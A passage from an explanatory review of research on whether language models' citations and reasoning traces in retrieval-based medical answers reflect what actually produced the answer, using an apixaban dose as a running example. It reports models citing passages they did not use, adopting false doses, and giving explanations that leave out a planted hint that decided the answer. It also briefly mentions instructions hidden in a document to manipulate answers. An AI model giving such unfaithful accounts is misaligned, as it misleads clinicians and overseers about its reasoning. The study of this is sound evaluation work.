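In the Joker example, the citation followed the words, which is good evidence that the model chose its citation at least partly by matching text. It is much weaker evidence about where the answer came from, because the model could have produced the same output in two ways. It may have known from training that Ledger played the Joker, or it may have taken his name from the passage about him and then cited the passage whose wording best matched the sentence.

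Khan and Bhuyan also suggest that a model instructed to answer only from the passages could be following that instruction when it cites the altered passage, since that passage does contain the words after the edit. They have not checked by hand how often this explains a moved citation. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their own test, which assumes that the inserted text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer.

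The apixaban label creates the same situation without any planting, because three of its passages give the same dose. A model could apply the three criteria correctly and then cite the passage on recurrent clots because its wording matches. The citation would be wrong even though the dose came from the label. To find out where the dose came from, a tester has to change the criteria.

### Changing the key fact

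Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran this kind of test on a large scale, mostly with dates. Their software finds a number that appears in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaces it throughout the passages with a false one, and runs the question again. A model that gives the false number has followed the passages, while one that repeats the original must have used its parametric memory, because the original is no longer in the prompt. The researchers exclude questions that contain the original number and discard answers that contain neither number.

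For example, when the edited passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, a Qwen model wrote 1967. When they dated the start of the medieval Seljuk Empire to 1866, the same model wrote the correct year, 1037, but cited two of the edited passages for it.

| Model | Answers that kept the remembered value | Share of those answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% (1 of 6) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% |
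| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% |

The number in each model's name is roughly its size in billions of weights. The four larger models cited remembered values about as often as values they took from the passages, so a reader can't tell from the presence of a citation which kind of value the model gave. The rate tends to rise with size within the Qwen family, but all these models are small by current standards, so we can't tell whether the trend continues in the largest models.

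In Khan and Bhuyan's test, Qwen2.5-7B moved its citation in 14.0% of cases on Natural Questions. In the present test, the same model kept a remembered value in 8.2% of cases. The questions and prompts differ, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with some moved citations belonging to answers that the model did take from a passage.

#### The size of the edit

How often a model keeps its remembered value depends on how far the false value is from the true one. When the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, Qwen2.5-7B kept the remembered value in 4.6% of cases. This rose to 8.2% for the standard edit of 18 to 40 years, and to 16.3% for an edit of 120 to 200 years. A model may be right to reject a wildly wrong date, so Abbas and colleagues describe their measure as resistance to contradicting evidence. For apixaban, 50 kg is a good choice of false value because it is a plausible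 threshold. A threshold of 5 kg would mainly test whether the model rejects absurd values.

A careless edit can also leave the original value visible to the model. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". When a model answered with that year, they counted the answer as coming from memory. Correcting this cut the measured rate of answers from memory from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. A tester who changes the apixaban threshold in the label must also change it in any guideline or review that the search returned.

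In about a quarter of its cases, the largest Qwen model gave the false value, mentioned the true one and objected that the source looked wrong, a response the test was not designed for. For example, it said the last season of the television show *Jersey Shore* aired in 2029, as the passages stated, but warned of a possible error. Abbas and colleagues count such answers as following the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

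#### When the model reads the new rule but misapplies it

A model can pass the date test by copying a number, but to pass the apixaban test it has to apply the new threshold to the patient. It may read "50 kg" and still fail to change the dose.

Models often fall short at this step when given real guideline updates. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models by giving them an old recommendation together with text from the updated guideline. The 1,709 revisions included changes to thresholds, doses and patient groups. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, recognised the revision in 98.0% of its answers but fully incorporated it in only 77.9%. Common failures included leaving out a detail or a critical qualification. The much smaller Qwen3-4B kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers,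 but that content may not have come from memory, because the old recommendation was in the prompt.

If the model still writes 2.5 mg of apixaban after the weight threshold in its source is changed from 60 kg to 50 kg, it may have answered from memory, rejected the new threshold or misapplied it. Asking for the threshold along with the dose would help distinguish these explanations. An answer of "60 kg" suggests memory, while "50 kg" with an unchanged dose suggests a failure to apply the rule.

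### Why removing a passage can change nothing

The simplest test is to delete the cited passage and see whether the answer changes, but this is often misleading when the prompt contains the same information twice. Suppose the search returns the apixaban label and a cardiology guideline that repeats the label's three criteria for reducing the dose. If the tester deletes either one, the model can use the other and give the same dose, so each passage appears to have had no effect. The tester would have to delete both to see that the model depended on them.

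A model may also have the answer in its parametric memory, which the tester can't delete. Abbas and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B their questions without any passages, and it still gave the original value for 220 of 425 claims. A deletion test would suggest that the passages didn't matter for those 220. Yet when the passages contained a false value, the model gave that value in 191 of the 220 cases, so it usually relied on the passages even when it could answer without them.

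#### ContextCite: many deletions at once

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, look for the sentences that influenced a statement by deleting many combinations of them. Each run keeps or drops every sentence in the prompt at random, with equal probability. The software doesn't need a new answer each time. It calculates the probability, *p*, that the model would still write the original statement, and then fits a simple formula to the results:

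log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *v*₁ is 1 if sentence 1 was in the prompt and 0 if not, and the weight *w*₁ estimates how much that sentence contributed. The constant *b* is the predicted value with every sentence removed. The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. ContextCite therefore needs few runs, and in one example it used 32 for a prompt of 98 sentences.

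ContextCite matched or beat simpler methods, including deleting one sentence at a time, at finding the sentences whose removal most reduced the probability that the model would generate the statement. When the researchers hid instructions in a document to manipulate the answer, ContextCite ranked the hidden text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

ContextCite can give a high weight to a sentence that does not support the statement, so it could also reveal that a model had taken its dose from the passage on recurrent clots. The correct passage may get a low weight if the model can produce the rule without it.

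Random deletion helps when two passages are redundant because it sometimes deletes both. Suppose that deleting the label and the guideline together lowers the score on the left side of the formula by 4, and deleting either one alone does nothing. If we ignore the push towards zero, the best-fitting formula gives each a weight of 2. Both passages now appear to matter, which is an improvement, but the formula wrongly predicts that deleting only one would lower the score by 2.

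The weights shrink quickly as copies accumulate. If five passages state the same rule, each gets a weight of only 0.25, and on average only one random run in 32 removes all five. ContextCite could easily miss all of them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their formula to fail when many sources contain the same information, and they suggest checking its predictions on deletions not used in the fitting.

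ContextCite also describes a problem that affects reasoning in several steps. The method scores each statement given the text the model has already written. If an answer first states that the patient meets two of the three criteria and then gives the dose, the dose may follow so directly from the first statement that the label gets little weight. A tester would also have to trace that first statement. Deleting part of a source can also change the meaning of what remains, as can splitting a document carelessly.

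Abbas and colleagues tried ContextCite on their altered-fact test, using Qwen2.5-7B and 64 runs per claim. It scored 0.507 at separating remembered values from values taken from the passages, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. ContextCite may still predict the effects of deletion well, as it was designed to do. But estimating how much the text as a whole raises the probability of an answer is different from predicting which of two conflicting values the model will choose.

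Its use is also limited because attributing one response takes about 32 times as much computation as writing it. *Learning to Attribute with Attention (2025)* points out that methods of this kind need new deletions for every example. The best signal that Abbas and colleagues compared took less computation and measured how much the passages changed the model's predictions at the disputed number. But it mostly detected what the model had already learned, and was too inaccurate for flagging individual citations. Van Dort and Heuss look for better evidence inside the model.

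### Following a source and resisting a false one

A problem with altered-fact tests is that the altered fact is usually false. A model that passes by changing the apixaban dose to 5 mg has recommended twice the right dose for this patient. It would presumably do the same if the error came from a misprint or a malicious web page.

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested whether models adopt wrong answers from retrieved text, using questions on six subjects, including 249 about drug doses. They multiplied the doses in the text by factors from 0.1 to 10. Across all six subjects, when GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document was wrong, it adopted the document's answer 60.8% of the time, compared with 31.3% for Claude Opus. Newer models may behave differently, but the experiment shows how much the outcome can depend on the edit.

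In one case, the correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, was 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg when it had no document. It changed its answer to match documents that gave 30 mg or 45 mg, but kept 20 mg when they gave 3 mg, 12 mg or 300 mg. A tester who tried only one wrong dose could therefore conclude either that GPT-4o follows its source or that it ignores it, depending on the dose.

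The prompt also affects how often a model follows the document it is given. Wu and colleagues found that a GPT-4 model did so less often when told to use reasonable judgement than when told to adhere strictly to the document. A hospital that tells its system to answer only from the label is asking for strict adherence, even when the label in its database contains a mistake.

More recent models also accept strange medical evidence. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatment's name in real clinical trials with a made-up word or the name of an unsuitable medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance. Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly drew the same conclusions as for the real treatment. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, "uncertain" answers rose by an average of less than 13 percentage points for every model.

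The wording of the questions makes these results less damning. The questions asked what "these studies" showed about a treatment, so a model that reported a benefit from a toxic dose of cocaine was reading the altered trials correctly. But it seldom warned that the trials were absurd, and a patient could take the answer as advice. HEG-TKG's answers, by contrast, usually stayed correct when its evidence contained false statements.

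No fixed rule about whom to trust can settle the matter, as Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, show with a simple model. A system earns 1 point for a right answer, loses 1 for a wrong one and gets 0 for declining to answer. If a share π of its sources is right, a system with a fixed rule has an expected score of

*S*(π) = π*S*(1) + (1 − π)*S*(0)

where *S*(1) is its average score when the source is right and *S*(0) its average when the source is wrong. This is a straight line, so a rule that does well with reliable sources and badly with unreliable ones can't be best everywhere.

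Pham Van and Tran tested whether models used their sources by giving them the same general-knowledge questions with right and wrong evidence. With one Qwen model, methods that followed the evidence scored 64 to 72 points per 100 questions when the evidence was right, and between −57 and −74 when it was wrong. Without any evidence, the model answered 43.4% of questions correctly and 44.6% incorrectly, a score of about −1. A method that scores 68 with right evidence and −65 with wrong evidence would therefore score higher than memory alone if more than about 48% of the evidence were right. An official drug label is far more reliable than that, so following it is normally the better policy. The case for following results from an open web search is weaker, particularly on subjects the model knows well.

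Their own system keeps the two answers separate, estimates how likely each is to be right, and uses a user-supplied figure for how often the sources are right. It scored 45.3 on a mixture of intact and damaged evidence, compared with 29.4 for the best existing method. It had no advantage where the model lacked the relevant knowledge.

A medical test should therefore include genuine revisions as well as false edits, since a system that follows both will repeat errors and one that rejects both will miss updates. The objections from the largest Qwen model suggest a third response, which is to flag the conflict. Given a label with a 50 kg threshold, a system could report that this text implies a dose of 5 mg but that the 60 kg threshold it learned in training implies 2.5 mg, and ask the doctor to check the current label before prescribing either.

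## What happens inside a model when it writes a citation?

Perturbation tests compare outputs, so they often can't explain why a model kept or changed its answer. Researchers who have a model's weights can look for better evidence in the calculations between the prompt and the answer. So far they have mostly studied fairly small models and short general-knowledge questions.

### Reading, recall and patching

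A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The list passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two contributions to it:

*x*ₗ = *x*ₗ₋₁ + *a*ₗ + *m*ₗ

Here *x*ₗ is the token's list after layer *l*. The term *a*ₗ comes from the layer's attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. For example, when a model is about to write a dose, a head could bring in "58 kg" from the patient's record. The term *m*ₗ comes from the feed-forward layer, also called an MLP, which works on each token separately and seems to hold much of the model's parametric memory. Researchers therefore often treat attention as reading and feed-forward layers as recall, although the division is rough.

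Activation patching is a perturbation test on these internal parts. Researchers run the model on two slightly different prompts, copy one part's output from the first run into the second, and measure how far the model's behaviour shifts towards that of the first run.

### How one model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss used patching to study Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model from Meta with 32 layers of 32 heads each. They gave it each question twice, once with a one-sentence document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant sentence of the same form. They told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant. In one example, the document gave Kampala as the capital of Uganda, and the researchers started the model's answer with "The capital of Uganda is".

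After naming the city, the model can open a square bracket to start a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers measured its preference as *D*, the bracket's raw score minus the full stop's. They then calculated how much of the difference between the two runs a patch accounts for:

score = (*D* patched − *D* irrelevant) / (*D* relevant − *D* irrelevant)

Suppose *D* is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying one head's output from the relevant run into the irrelevant run raises *D* to 1, the score is 3/6, so that head restores half the difference. Copying in the opposite direction shows which parts the model needs.

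The decision to cite developed in three stages. In the first, the model matched names. The earliest feed-forward layer added information to "Uganda" in the document, and the model passed this on to "Uganda" in the question. The question was identical in both runs, but replacing only the model's internal representation of "Uganda" in the question restored or prevented the citation. Van Dort and Heuss infer that this representation marks the country as one the document mentions.

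Many heads and feed-forward layers contributed in the second stage, between layers 10 and 20. Disrupting a single head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%, so citing was easier to disrupt than to induce. The researchers suggest these parts check several conditions that must all hold. In the third stage, later parts of the model raised the bracket's score above the full stop's.

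Name matching would be a poor way to choose a source for the apixaban dose, because all three passages in section 2.1 of the label are about apixaban and give 2.5 mg twice daily. However, the experiment may exaggerate the importance of name matching. An irrelevant sentence would normally name a different subject, so the two runs differed in the feature the model appeared to use. The researchers didn't test a document that named Uganda but gave some other fact about it.

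#### Increasing and reducing citations

Van Dort and Heuss then strengthened or weakened the parts they had found by multiplying each part's output by a constant. Strengthening them by 20% restored more than 90% of the citations the model had wrongly left out and hardly affected the answers. Weakening the most important parts to 60% of their normal strength removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents.

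These results confirm that these parts of the model affect citing, but they don't show that the parts distinguish good citations from bad ones. Across the full set of questions, strengthening them produced more citations to relevant documents but also slightly more to irrelevant ones, and weakening them reduced both.

Strengthening the same parts of the model by 20% had some effect on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The share of answers that cited all the necessary documents and no others rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. Some of the failures were only in format, such as "from Document 1" instead of a bracketed number.

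#### Can citing run alongside answering?

If a model cited a document because it had used that document to answer, its internal representation of the answer should be one of the main influences on the citation. Patching showed that this representation was not one of them. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that a separate process, based on shortcuts such as name matching, can generate the citation while the model works out the answer. The model could then recall the answer, Kampala, from training and cite the document merely because the document and the question both mention Uganda.

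This evidence is indirect because the researchers did not map the parts of the model that produce the answer, so they don't know how many of those parts also help with citing. One of their results suggests some overlap. When they strengthened the citation parts on HotpotQA, the share of correct answers rose from 55% to 64%.

Patching also identifies individual parts of the model without showing how they connect. The measure cannot always distinguish a part that favours citing from one that discourages ending the sentence. The detailed analysis covers one model with 8 billion weights, answering one-fact questions from a single template, with the opening of the answer already written. Working out a dose from three criteria and a patient's record is much harder.

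### How retrieved and remembered facts compete

Studies of how models answer from a passage have reached larger models. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Knowledge Utilization Mechanisms in LLM-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, examined five models, including the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3. They measured how strongly attention linked the answer words in a passage to the rest of the passage, to the question and to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. They describe four overlapping stages:

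1. **Refinement:** the model works out what the passage contains.
2. **Elicitation:** it connects the passage to the question and judges whether the passage is relevant.
3. **Expression:** the passage starts to shape the answer.
4. **Contestation:** in the last layers, the passage's answer competes with the remembered one.

Elicitation resembles the name matching that van Dort and Heuss found, because in both the model links the document to the question before it writes anything. Contestation matters most for causal use, because it could show which source determined the answer.

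Wang and colleagues tried to influence that competition by switching off neurons, the units inside feed-forward layers. They chose neurons that were active mainly when the model had a passage ("passage neurons") or mainly when it had none ("memory neurons"). The table shows the percentage of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3's answers that exactly matched the correct one, averaged over three question sets.

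| Neurons switched off | With a correct passage | With a noisy passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 16.8 |
| Passage neurons | 43.3 | 18.1 |
| Memory neurons | 49.4 | 13.3 |

As expected, switching off passage neurons reduced accuracy most when the passage was correct and raised it slightly when the passage was noisy. But switching off memory neurons also reduced accuracy when the passage contained the answer. The model evidently needs some memory neurons to use a passage, so their activity does not prove that an answer came from memory.

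#### Attention to a passage the model did not use

Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, separated the two sources, the passage and the model's memory, more sharply by editing the passages. For a question about where the Space Needle is, they replaced "Seattle" with "New York", so a model that answered "New York" must have copied it from the passage. To make the model answer from memory, they replaced "Seattle" with a punctuation mark. They then used patching to find the circuit, or group of model parts, that produced each kind of answer.

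The circuits for copying an answer from the passage and for answering from memory had little in common. About ten attention heads accounted for nearly all of the copying, while answering from memory involved more than 30 heads and relied more on feed-forward layers. When the researchers increased attention to the answer's place in the passage, the model switched to the passage's version in 92% of the cases where it had answered from memory. Disabling the main feed-forward layers in the memory circuit had the same effect in 68%.

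Basu and colleagues built a citation method, AttnAttrib, on one head in the copying circuit that attended precisely to the answer's place in the passage. The method cites the text that this head attends to most as the model writes, so it needs no extra runs. It found the labelled source more accurately than asking the model to name its source or searching for the most similar sentence, and it was also reliable with the 70-billion-weight Llama 3. For longer answers, deleting the sentences that AttnAttrib picked reduced the probability of the answer more than deleting those picked by other methods. This is better evidence than a match with labels that the model used those sentences to produce its answer.

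But the head attended to the same place even when the model answered from memory. AttnAttrib could therefore highlight the right line of the apixaban label although the model had recalled the dose from training. Attention shows where the model could have found the answer, but a tester needs a further intervention to establish whether the model got it there.

The experiment also did not test passages that agree with what the model remembers. In the memory cases, the passage had a punctuation mark where the answer should be. Post-rationalized citations usually point to passages that agree with the model's memory, and they are hardest to detect there because both circuits could be active and favour the same answer.

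### Scores for detecting unsupported statements

Several research groups use internal signals to flag answers that a doctor should check. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, calculate two scores as the model writes each token. The external context score compares the token with the retrieved words that an attention head attends to most, using cosine similarity between their internal representations. The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's prediction of the next token. A weighted combination gives the hallucination score:

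*H* = α × (sum of parametric knowledge scores) − β × (sum of external context scores)

The weights α and β are positive, and the sums cover only the layers and heads most closely linked to errors. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, 1,006 of 1,024 heads had higher average context scores for accurate answers than for answers with unsupported or contradictory statements. Feed-forward layers near the end of the model changed the predictions more when the answer was inaccurate.

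The researchers measured each detector by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen bad answer a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On RAGTruth, a set of answers labelled by people, ReDeEP's best AUC was between 0.75 and 0.82 for three Llama models, compared with 0.71 to 0.81 for the best existing method for each model.

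*InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calculated the same two scores with Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on questions about company reports, and used them to check both that model's answers and those of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) looked specifically at citations, in reports that two Llama models wrote from up to 15 documents. It calculated four scores at the moment the model writes a citation number, including the size of the feed-forward contribution and whether it points in the same direction as the attention contribution.

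| Method | Model that wrote the answers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterpDetect | Qwen3-0.6B | 63.9% | 89.8% |
| InterpDetect | GPT-4.1 mini | 62.9% | 94.0% |
| FACTUM | Llama-3.2-3B | 48.4% | 69.3% |
| FACTUM | Llama-3.1-8B | 33.4% | 68.8% |

The tasks differ, so the table doesn't show which method is better, but both raise many false alarms. Two-thirds of the citations that FACTUM flagged in the larger model's reports were correct. FACTUM's best AUC was 0.737, well above the 0.54 to 0.67 that Dassen and colleagues got from ReDeEP's scores on the same reports. On the financial questions, GPT-5, which only read the answer and the source, detected errors more accurately than InterpDetect.

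All three methods learn from labels that record whether the source supports the statement or citation. A correct answer that the model recalled from memory would count as a good example if its citation matched, so high accuracy on these labels can't show that a method detects whether the source influenced the answer.

The findings about memory also conflict. ReDeEP associates strong feed-forward activity with errors, whereas Dassen and colleagues, who measured it differently, found more of it when citations were correct. They suggest that the model uses its memory to confirm what it reads. But we would also expect strong recall alongside a correct citation if the model already knew the fact and attached a matching document. Neither study can distinguish between these explanations.

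### Measuring how much each sentence changes the output

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, test for influence more directly with a method named ARC-JSD. It deletes one sentence from the prompt and recalculates the model's predictions for every token of the answer it has already written. The score for sentence *i* is

*J*(*i*) = Σⱼ JSD(*P*ⱼ with all sentences, *P*ⱼ without sentence *i*)

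*P*ⱼ is the set of probabilities the model gives to all possible tokens at position *j* in the answer. Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far apart two such sets are and is zero if they are identical. ContextCite instead uses only the probability of the answer itself.

In one medical example, the prompt contained four sentences about ACE inhibitors, a group of blood pressure drugs, and asked why patients shouldn't take them during pregnancy. The model correctly answered that they can harm the fetus. It also listed high potassium and sudden swelling as dangers during pregnancy, although the text gave these only as general side effects. The sentence about pregnancy scored 20.31 and the one about side effects scored 16.71. The sentence about side effects had clearly influenced the answer, even though it didn't support listing those effects as dangers during pregnancy.

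ARC-JSD identified the sentence that the dataset labels as the evidence about 10.7% more accurately on average than earlier methods, including ContextCite, and was up to three times faster. It also compared well on Qwen3-Next-80B, a model with 80 billion weights. But if a model had relied on a different sentence and ARC-JSD correctly identified it, that result would count as an error.

If every sentence scores close to zero, Li and colleagues suggest warning the user that the model used no passage. The warning could be wrong when two sources in the prompt give the same rule, because ARC-JSD deletes only one sentence at a time and the model can still read the rule in the other source.

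### Testing detectors on answers of known origin

To test these signals more fairly, researchers need answers whose origin they already know. Abbas and colleagues got them from their altered-fact test, in which a model either repeats the false value in the passages or gives the original from memory. They compared ten methods for telling whether an answer came from the passages or from memory. Nine used the model's output probabilities. The tenth used a separate model to judge whether the passages supported the claim, and it did no better than chance.

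Removing passages one at a time worked poorly, with an AUC between 0.54 and 0.67. The best signals compared the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the passages, and had an average AUC of 0.79. Measures of the model's confidence with the passages present were no better than chance for five of the six models. Abbas and colleagues explain that once the passage is in the prompt, a fact the model already knew and one it has just read look alike. They did not test signals from attention or from the model's internal representations, so methods such as ReDeEP might do better.

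The AUC for Abbas and colleagues' own signal, one of the best, fell from 0.78 to 0.65 when they considered only facts that Qwen2.5-7B could produce without any passages, for which post-rationalization is most likely. Across all six models, at most 45% of the answers that the detector flagged had come from memory, so most warnings would have been wrong.

### Long clinical answers and closed models

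Long clinical answers are difficult for all these methods. A dose may depend on a guideline, several entries in a patient's record and text that the model wrote a few sentences earlier, so a single passage or attention head may not account for it. The computation for ARC-JSD also grows with the square of the number of sentences, so doubling the length of a record roughly quadruples the computation. Li and colleagues published two medical examples, each with a context of only four sentences.

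The reports in FACTUM are closer in length, averaging about 780 tokens from the smaller model and 1,090 from the larger one, but they are not clinical. The results also changed with model size. In the smaller model, attention and feed-forward contributions pointed in more similar directions when the citation was correct, but the best detector for the larger model relied on the opposite pattern. Findings about citing in a model with 8 billion weights may therefore not hold for much larger ones. The studies of models with 70 or 80 billion weights examined how they use passages to answer, not what leads them to write a citation.

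Outside researchers can't apply patching to closed models such as GPT-5, because their developers don't release the weights. Abbas and colleagues note that the leading closed models don't even provide the probabilities needed for their simpler test. Tan and colleagues instead run the answers of a closed model, GPT-4.1 mini, through a small open model. The small model's internal signals show how it processes the finished text, but not how GPT-4.1 mini wrote it. A hospital that uses a closed model can still edit the passages and compare the answers.

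## Do the written reasoning steps determine the medical answer?

A doctor who wants to know why a model chose a dose will usually read its reasoning trace. Developers can make the trace look more dependable by having the model cite a source at every step. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning from supplied references, requires the model to cite references at the end of each step, unless the step only draws a conclusion from earlier ones.

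For the 82-year-old patient, such a trace might cite the record for the age and weight, cite the label for the three criteria, and conclude that the dose is 2.5 mg twice daily. If the record also contained a pharmacist's note reading "apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily", the model could copy the dose from the note and still write the same trace. Every citation would be correct and the conclusion would follow from the steps, but the trace would leave out the note that decided the dose. If the pharmacist had written 5 mg by mistake, the model might have written a trace justifying 5 mg.

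*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls this a shortcut. In faithful reasoning, the prompt influences the answer through the trace, but in a shortcut, something in the prompt affects the answer directly. A dose recalled from parametric memory could bypass the trace in much the same way.

A doctor can't detect a shortcut by checking that the answer follows from the steps, because a model may reach the same answer without using them. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) therefore also alters the steps and checks whether the model's decision changes to match. In the apixaban trace, a tester could change the weight from 58 kg to 68 kg. A model that relied on its written steps would then answer 5 mg.

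Two studies from 2023 introduced the main tests. Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues in prompts and found that models' explanations never mentioned the cues that had influenced their answers. Lanham and colleagues altered the written reasoning steps and found that the answers often stayed the same.

### Redacting the facts that a step cites

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 MedQA exam questions. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and supported each step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then redacted one quotation at a time from the question and asked again. Redacting the quotation changed the answer for only 10% to 12% of the steps, depending on the model.

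Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the written reasoning steps often don't determine the model's answers. But they removed facts from the question rather than steps from the written reasoning, and the model could write new reasoning from what remained. The test therefore shows whether the answer depended on a fact, but provides little evidence about whether it depended on the written step.

A fact can also influence an answer without being necessary. In one example, a baby boy has recurrent bacterial infections, pale skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together point to Chediak–Higashi syndrome, a rare immune disorder. Redacting "recurrent bacterial infections" leaves the next sentence, which says he has been hospitalized several times for bacterial infections, so a good doctor wouldn't change the diagnosis either. The tests that deleted passages had the same problem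 when two sources gave the same rule.

The paper also concludes that redaction improved answers more often than it harmed them, but accuracy over all the questions fell from 92% to 90% for ChatGPT, from 86% to 78% for Claude and from 89% to 84% for Gemini. When a model had first answered correctly, 5% to 11% of redactions made the answer wrong. When it had first answered wrongly, 14% to 31% made the answer right, but this range comes from only 8 to 14 questions per model.

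*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) removed clinical concepts that models had cited and found that 19.2% of the cited symptoms and 31.8% of the cited anatomical terms had affected the answer. In one case, heart anomalies and an underactive parathyroid gland affected the answer, but the mother's substance use, which the model also cited, did not. Symptoms may have the lowest percentage partly because several of them often suggest the same disease.

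### Hints that the explanation leaves out

Afolabi and colleagues got clearer evidence by adding a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is option B" when B was wrong. They used software to search the explanations for any acknowledgement of the hint.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
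| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

The researchers knew the hint had changed the answers because it was the only addition to the question. An explanation that gave only clinical reasons for the hinted option therefore left out the deciding factor. The software may have missed subtle acknowledgements of the hint, but probably not enough to change the result for ChatGPT and Gemini.

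Claude's acknowledgements would have alerted a careful reader to the hint, but Claude chose the wrong option about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint. It never acknowledged a hint that pointed to the right option.

A line announcing the correct answer is an unusually blunt hint, and a model may treat it as an instruction. The prompt also asked for only two to four sentences of reasoning, which left little room to discuss the hint. In clinical use, the closest equivalent is probably a referral letter that already names a diagnosis. *MedOmni-45°* (2025) tests seven types of hint in medical questions and similarly scores a trace as faithful if it mentions the hint that changed the answer.

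Afolabi and colleagues showed each model three example questions whose correct answer was always B, then a question with the correct answer elsewhere. The position of the answers had almost no effect, as the models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases. No explanation mentioned position, but there was hardly any influence to report.

### Ratings by physicians and laypeople

Five physicians and ten laypeople also rated the three models' answers to 30 questions from r/AskDocs, a medical forum on Reddit. The physicians scored ChatGPT at 4.03 out of 5 for medical accuracy, Claude at 3.65 and Gemini at 3.49, and judged ChatGPT's answers the least likely to cause harm. Laypeople saw less difference, giving ChatGPT 3.98 and Claude 3.91 for trustworthiness. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand.

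The models were told to answer concisely and were not asked for a reasoning trace, and the raters had no information about what had determined each answer. Their scores therefore measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Changing the clinical details

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, with 14 models and four sets of medical questions. They wrote 30 automatic edits, 17 for the reasoning trace and 13 for the question. The question edits included changing the patient's age or sex, turning "reports" into "does not report", and replacing "mild" with "severe".

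For edits that changed clinical details in the question, the researchers checked whether the new trace mentioned the change and whether the answer was different. Their main measure, the Chain-Decoupling Rate (CDR), counts the cases where neither happened:

CDR = edits that the trace doesn't mention and that leave the answer unchanged / all edits

The rate was 72.9% across 10,615 edited questions. It covers only the 11 openly available models because the researchers had not stored the traces of the three closed ones.

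| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the edit | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Trace doesn't mention the edit | 72.9% | 16.6% |

Software usually detected a mention by searching for the new word, which could miss a paraphrase. But using a language model to check the meaning of each trace gave almost the same rate, 74.3%.

A low rate isn't necessarily a good sign. Meditron-7B, a medical model, had the lowest rate, 25.6%, but only because it changed its answer without mentioning the edit in 52.5% of cases. A small model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 had a rate of 50.9%, and it also often changed its answer without mentioning why.

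#### When an unchanged answer is right

Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions. For 98.5% of them, both judged that the original answer was still defensible or that the case was ambiguous. They never agreed that an edit had clearly made a different answer correct.

This check makes the 72.9% harder to interpret. If the original answer is still defensible, a model has good reason to keep it, so the rate depends mainly on whether the trace mentions the edit, which it doesn't always need to do. For example, if an edit changes a man to a woman in a question about how a drug works, a model that notices the change, correctly finds it irrelevant and doesn't mention it still adds to the CDR. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their word search can't detect when a model silently takes a change into account.

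Their leading example is more troubling, but it doesn't clearly show unfaithful reasoning. The original question is about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, and Llama-3.1-8B correctly chooses acetazolamide. The edited question is about chronic mountain sickness, a different condition. The model's new trace begins by treating mountain sickness as another name for the acute form, and the model chooses acetazolamide again. It evidently misread the question, but the trace may accurately record that misreading, and a doctor who read it could spot the mistake.

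A better test would use edits that should change both the reasoning and the answer. For example, raising the apixaban patient's weight from 58 kg to 68 kg would leave only the age criterion met. If the trace still listed two criteria and the model still gave 2.5 mg, the model would have failed to account for the new weight.

#### Editing the trace itself

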